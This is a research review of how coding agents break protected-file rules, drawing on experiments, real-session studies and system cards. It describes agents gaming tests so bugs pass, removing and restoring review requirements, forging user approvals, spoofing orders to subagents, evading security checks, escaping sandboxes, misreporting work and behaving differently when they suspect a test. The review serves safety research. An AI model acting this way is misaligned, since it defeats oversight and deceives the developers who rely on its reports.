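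A judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's original instruction, and the share of notes containing a standing rule ranged from 69% to 94% across the Claude models. Narrower wording helped only a little, since notes rated as narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, but those notes also raised its rate of unsafe actions.

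A second experiment is more directly relevant to protected files. In ten harmless sessions, the agent found a failing test beside a code file that it could not write to. The code was right and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the correct fix. The agent typically noted that the code file was frozen and that it should update any test that conflicted with the code. The researchers then gave agents 50 cases in which the frozen code was wrong and the test was right. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the bug, compared with 3% of runs without memory and 1% with transcripts. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, and most of the altered tests required that behavior.

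Unlike these agents, the ones on ImpossibleBench had a written rule against changing the tests, but notes still made Opus 4.8 edit the tests far more often. In one Sonnet 5 run there, a note worked as a counter-argument to the rule. The agent dismissed the instruction not to modify tests as boilerplate and deleted a contradictory assertion, which Sonnet 5 had left alone in all six runs without memory.

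The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out the failure, so the rates don't indicate how often it happens in practice. But an agent can easily turn a real exception into a false permission. If a developer writes "fine, change limits.yaml this once" and the agent notes that the user allows edits to limits.yaml, the next session starts with what looks like the user's general permission to edit the file, despite the rule protecting it. A better note would give the date, the reason and the single edit that the developer approved.

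### Correct decisions that lead to wrong ones

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that an agent can apply an exception too broadly within one session, even without a note and even if every earlier decision was right.

The researchers had agents work through queues of ten items, such as files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, for instance because of an active legal hold. In half of the runs, the third item was an ordinary file, and in the other half it was a file whose legal hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. They compared how often agents deleted the seventh item in the two conditions.

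All 13 open models broke the rule more often after the lifted hold, although for the least affected model the difference was only four runs in 1,536. For Nemotron-3.5, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. The agents seem to have copied their own earlier action instead of checking the new item. When the researchers changed the record so that the agent appeared to have skipped the third file, it became more likely to skip the seventh. The same change to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect.

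In one closing report, an agent that had deleted a file still on hold wrote "No legal hold conflicts encountered" and said the file had been released, though the release applied to the other file. Labeling each item with its status removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested, more than restating the rule did. The labels worked much better than the status table in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, perhaps because the status was next to the item.

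The task prompts in these queues did not state the rule, so an agent had to infer it from the label on each item. A separate test in a simulated telephone company included a written rule against lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. After correctly lifting a similar suspension, Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 237 of 384 runs, compared with 18 after an unrelated permitted change. Three other models, all with reasoning turned on, showed smaller effects in the same direction.

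All 13 models are small enough to run on one graphics card, so these effects may be larger or smaller in the models behind most coding agents. But a one-time permission to edit limits.yaml would create the same situation.

### When the earlier turns contradict the instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether models follow an explicit instruction when their apparent earlier answers contradict it. A user told the model to answer every question in a certain way, for example with the word "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 exchanges in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU" each time, and asked a new question. They tested 13 models with fixed phrases and with fuller tasks, such as translating into Russian after a history of French translations, using 420 trials for each model and condition.

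Averaged over all history lengths, models followed the instruction in 27% of trials with fixed phrases and 43% with the fuller tasks. With fixed phrases, only six of the 13 models still followed it more than half the time after three contrary turns, but Llama 3.3 70B still complied in 95% of trials after 50 contrary turns. Follow-up tests with three models suggest that varied replies weakened the pattern. This is mildly encouraging for coding agents, whose replies are seldom identical.

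The content of the instruction mattered to some models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to true or friendly statements, such as "I love being helpful", in 87% of trials and to false or hostile ones in 6%. Saebo and colleagues saw coding agents drift toward privacy and security when comments contained arguments for them. A freeze on a configuration file doesn't involve values like these.

Reasoning before answering helped substantially, raising GPT-5.2's compliance on the fuller tasks from 57% to 92%. But some reasoning used the conversation history as grounds for departing from the instruction. When Hermes-4 70B was told to translate into Russian, it reasoned that the user must have meant French because its earlier answers were in French, and it continued in French. In another trial, its reasoning settled on "USA" but it answered "EU".

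The conflict is artificial, because a real user would normally complain long before the fiftieth wrong answer. But in an unattended coding session, the replies may go unread.

### Which effects need a long context

Saved notes and earlier decisions mislead models in short contexts too. For all five Claude models in the risky coding scenarios, a saved note of a few lines did more harm than the much longer transcript of the session behind it, though only barely for Opus 4.8. Many of the models Camassa and Shiller tested stopped following their instruction after one to three short exchanges. Tian and colleagues found the precedent effect in queues of only two items, and three further precedents added little. The rise in violations did not grow consistently with queue length. Between queues of ten and queues of 30, it fell from 29 points to 19 for Qwen3.5-4B and grew from 23 to 27 for Qwen3.5-9B.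 A long session mainly gives an agent more chances to acquire a misleading precedent.

A model can lose a rule in compaction even in a short session, though in normal use a session has to grow long before the harness compacts it. Chen triggered compaction in short sessions, and GLM-5.1 kept the rule perfectly when its 5,900-token history was left uncompressed. That control is far too short to rule out other effects of length at several hundred thousand tokens.

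Length does seem to make the summaries themselves worse. Wang and colleagues varied the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same size. In sessions with many tool calls, the best summarizers kept around 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the best open model kept 36%. Summarizers also tended to keep rules from late in the history better than early ones, and standing rules usually come early.

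Compacting earlier means compacting more often, which could cancel the benefit. If each summary of 10,000 tokens of context kept a rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would survive the ten compactions needed to get through 100,000 tokens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Waiting and compacting once gives almost exactly the same result. The real figure for repeated compaction might be higher, since a rule already in one short summary may be easier to carry into the next, but Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions.

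## Reports from real coding sessions and from developers

The experiments so far deliberately gave an agent a rule and often a reason to break it. In real use both may be absent, and a violation is recorded only if somebody notices it. These records are good evidence of which failures happen and what harm they do, but weaker evidence of how often they happen.

### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. About 60% took place in a code editor such as Cursor and the rest in a terminal, mostly with Claude Code. The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected or made a correction. GPT-5.4 extracted these episodes from the sessions, and a second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two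 people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

The table gives the percentage of episodes with each kind of failure. One episode can have several.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
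| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Between 38.3% and 48.5% of the episodes involved a broken constraint, an unrequested action or both, depending on how much the two categories overlap. Many of the constraints were about how to work, such as not asking for confirmation or keeping a database change small. Others were more serious, and some agents ran destructive commands on cloud infrastructure without permission. Tang and colleagues do not count protected-file rules separately.

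Broken constraints made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions than in editor sessions, but terminal users objected to them less often per message. Terminal sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message and editor sessions had 0.132. Multiplying by the shares in the table gives roughly 2.5 broken constraints per 100 messages in the terminal and 4.3 in the editor. Similarly, broken constraints became a larger share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of episodes per message fell, so the number of broken constraints per message could have fallen too.

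GPT-5.4 also assigned causes, attributing 73.7% of the broken constraints to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context. The low figure for lost context does not show that forgetting is a minor problem, because the judge used the first category for any failure that no other cause explained. If compaction had removed a rule and the log did not show it, the judge would probably have put the failure there. The judge agreed with the human labels for causes only 72% of the time.

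Most of these failures wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust, and only 8.5% damaged the code or another system. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work.

I estimate that the agent also misreported its work in about one in six episodes where it broke a constraint, based on the percentages above and the overlap that Tang and colleagues report.

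### Violations that nobody complained about

A judge model that reads whole transcripts can also find violations the developer missed. In August 2026, a group of researchers reported searching 8,600 real sessions this way, from their own coding work and from SWE-chat, the public collection that Lim and Neo used. They looked for two behaviors. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its own work, for example by switching off a git hook or skipping a required review. In overselling, the agent gives the user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the transcript supports.

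The researchers refined a written rubric for each behavior by trying it on samples, reading the severe verdicts themselves and having GPT-5.6 Sol argue against them. Claude Opus 5 was the judge. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. The user's permission excused a bypass only if the user knew about that particular bypass, so "just get it done" was not enough. Restoring the check afterward did not excuse a bypass either.

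Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In one session, a repository required an approving review and a passing test run before code could be merged into its main branch. The agent removed both requirements, merged its own work and restored the requirements. This closely resembles unlocking limits.yaml, editing it and locking it again.

Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose projects had detailed review rules. The agents broke several of these rules. During ordinary work, they wrote to execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit, which amounts to breaking a protected-file rule.

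The concentration in one user's sessions shows how much the rate depends on opportunity. An agent cannot evade a check that does not exist, so

share of sessions with evasion = share of sessions with a check × share of those in which the agent evades it.

The researchers do not report how many sessions had a check. If half did, the overall rate of 1.9% would mean that agents severely evaded the check in 3.8% of the sessions that had one. If one in ten did, the figure would be 19%. The overall rate helps estimate how many incidents to expect across many sessions, but a team with strict rules should expect a rate above 2%.

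### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were GitHub issues, and the others came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers classified 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

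They found the model at fault in 168 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports in both groups. The most common model failure, in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an instruction. In 38 of these, the model ignored an instruction that was still in the context, and in 28, compaction had removed it. These add up to more than 56, so some reports presumably described both. One agent wrote that it gets focused on the problem and skips checking the rules, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

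Half of the unfollowed instructions had therefore dropped out of the context, a much larger proportion than the 4.3% of episodes that Tang and colleagues attribute to lost context. Session length may explain the difference, since the median session in their data had only three to five user messages and probably ended long before compaction. People who file GitHub issues may also be more likely to report compaction, because they have often investigated what went wrong and the harness's developers can fix it. The reports confirm that real users run into the failure that Chen produced in the laboratory.

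The reports also confirm that hooks covering only the Edit and Write tools leave a gap. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell.

Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40% were at least partly permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false statements about what it had done in another 11%.

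### Why complaints cannot give a rate

The number of public reports depends on three quantities:

reports = sessions × chance of harm per session × chance that the user reports the harm.

Zhong and colleagues have 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but the number of sessions and the share of accidents that users report are unknown. If Claude Code had twice as many sessions, and its users were equally likely to report harm, it would be the safer of the two. It could also be the more dangerous one if its users report harm less often. The 290 reports are also compatible with one accident in a thousand sessions or one in a million.

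Comparisons between causes have the same problem. The 38 ignored instructions and 28 lost ones would reflect how common the two failures are only if users reported both equally often. People also report disasters more readily than nuisances. A developer whose home directory was deleted will post about it online, while one who finds an unwanted change in limits.yaml will probably just revert it.

Tang and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they know the number of sessions. But their count of failures still depends on complaints in the chat, so it misses edits that developers quietly undo. They expect developers to object more reliably to broken constraints than to small bugs, so the 38.3% may overstate the share of failures that were broken constraints. The count of broken rules is probably too low, because developers cannot object to violations they don't notice.

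### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Model developers can see things that outsiders can't, including how their own staff use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers both tests and internal monitoring. The main test is an automated audit of the model's behavior in a large number of simulated situations.

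According to the audit, the model ignores explicit constraints less than earlier Claude models. But it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Claude Opus 5, and it is slightly more willing to bypass a requirement for human approval. The first result is encouraging for a rule like the freeze on limits.yaml, but the other two are worrying because the comment in the upload module is an unverifiable claim that somebody has lifted the freeze. Anthropic also writes that the audit has "relatively thin coverage" of very long tasks, so it is a poor guide to how these tendencies change late in a session.

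For the monitoring, an automated system searched the company's internal traffic for misbehavior. It found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, where a completion is presumably one output of the model. In each case the model was trying to finish a task for a user. Three cases involved the kinds of safeguards that protect files:

- A deletion required the user's explicit approval. The model supplied a quotation in which the user approved it, but the user had never written those words.
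- A subagent refused to post a code review without the user's direct order. The model started another subagent with a message that claimed to come from the user and to be the order.
- A faulty security check was blocking every version-control command. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognize it.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier can block risky actions, stopped the last two. The invented approval is the most worrying for a team with protected files. Naming the person who may lift a rule helps if the agent asks them, but not if the agent can write the approval itself, so the approval has to come through a channel the agent can't write to.

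OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

The figure of 0.01% sounds far lower than the 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions with severe evasion, but the two count different things. A long session can include hundreds of completions. If each had a 0.01% chance of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 200 completions would be

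1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

Violations probably cluster in a few sessions, which would lower the true figure per session. Anthropic's traffic also includes test transcripts, and its monitoring misses whatever the automated system fails to flag. The calculation shows only that the two figures don't contradict each other.

OpenAI's tests come closer to file protection, though they measure caution about risky actions rather than obedience to a project's own rule. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card of an older OpenAI model, describes a test of whether agents avoid deleting data they shouldn't. Incidents had fallen by about two thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and the data was recoverable in about half of the remaining ones. In another test, the model asked for confirmation in 94% of general cases where it should have, and in nearly all cases involving payments or important messages. A protected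 file in an ordinary project would presumably be a general case.

### Whether tests predict behavior in use

The public records don't allow a comparison between how models rank for rule-breaking in tests and how they rank in real use. The editor logs that Tang and colleagues used don't identify the model, and Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labeled responses in SWE-chat. In the search through 8,600 sessions, each model had handled a different, non-random set of tasks, so the researchers warn against comparing models. Kimi K3 got past locks in Lim and Neo's test even when a rule forbade it, but no record shows whether it also does so for paying users.

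Anthropic's reports allow one comparison, between Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1. The newer model behaved better overall in the automated audit, and Anthropic estimates from monitoring that it gets around restrictions at a rate "probably below" that of Mythos 5. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two models from one company, whose own staff judged both the tests and the monitored use.

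An outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, by submitting code to a compiler that ran elsewhere. This happened in one of thousands of trials. When the partner searched its older records, it found that Fable 5 had done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluations did not catch this or other recent incidents.

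Tests have predicted the kinds of failure better than their frequency. As in the experiments, agents in real projects remove protections and restore them, use the shell when a file tool blocks them, lose instructions in compaction and misreport what they did. But at least 87% of runs in Lim and Neo's test got past an unexplained lock, while 1.9% of real sessions contained severe evasion, although both sets of figures draw on SWE-chat sessions. The definitions differ, and a judge would not call every removed read-only flag severe. Most of the gap, though, is probably because every test session contained a locked file that the agent needed to change, and few real sessions do.

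### Suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness could make tests look better than real use, including tests of the newest Claude models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, are again one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most scenarios were impossible to solve without leaving it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

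That is a huge improvement within a few months. But both 5.2 models also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate measurement, in which an investigator model inspected the tested model's internal activity during the audit. A judge scored each transcript, and a score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that awareness of a test had apparently shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high. cheema points out that Anthropic does not say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

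A rough upper limit on the distortion comes from assuming that the model never breaks the rule in runs where it suspects a test. If those runs are a share a of the total, the violation rate in the other runs is the observed rate divided by (1 − a), as shown in the last column of the table.

| Model | Left the sandbox | Awareness shaped a choice | Rate in unsuspecting runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
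| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% | 5.4% |

Even on this pessimistic assumption, most of the improvement remains. The Opus 5.5 result is also reassuring, because that model was about as test-aware as Mythos 5.1 but left the sandbox far less often. However, the calculation applies the audit's awareness figures to the sandbox scenarios, where suspicion of a test may have been much more common, since a task that can only be solved by escaping looks like a trap. If 90% of the Mythos 5.2 runs there involved such suspicion, the limit would be 31%.

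Tests that continue real sessions, like Lim and Neo's, seem to arouse less suspicion. OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5.5, running the new model on a sample that resembles real traffic. In thezvi's summary, that model was less likely than its predecessor to present partial answers as complete or to invent tool results, but more likely to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers. OpenAI thinks false alarms may explain some of the change.

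### Rare opportunities and long sessions

Even a large collection of sessions may contain few real tests of a protected-file rule. Suppose that 5% of sessions have such a rule, and that in 2% of those the quickest fix is in the protected file. These numbers are invented but don't seem unreasonable. The 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied would then contain about 21 opportunities to break the rule. If the agent broke it in 40% of them, there would be about eight violations, some of which would go unnoticed. Dividing the eight into short and long sessions, with and without a counter-argument, would leave about two per group. That is too few to compare the groups, so real sessions can show that the failure occurs but can't replace the crossed experiment.

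None of the three outside collections gives violation rates by session length in its main results, and neither do Anthropic's or OpenAI's figures. Such a breakdown would also be less reliable for Tang and colleagues' data, because they shortened the agent's long replies to keep the logs manageable. The limit was 5,000 characters per reply in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones, so GPT-5.4 received the least of what the agent did in the sessions where length might matter most. Developers' messages stayed complete, so it could still find their objections.

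The researchers released their labels and information about each session, and recorded the turn numbers of the messages that support each episode. Someone could probably use this to calculate how often developers object at the 5th, 20th and 50th message, but the result would be hard to interpret. Each objection adds a message, so sessions that go badly become longer, which would link length to failure even if length didn't cause failures. Developers who give up early would weaken the link. The number of user messages is also a poor measure of context length. A better analysis would use the number of tokens in the context at each edit and whether the rule was still in the context.
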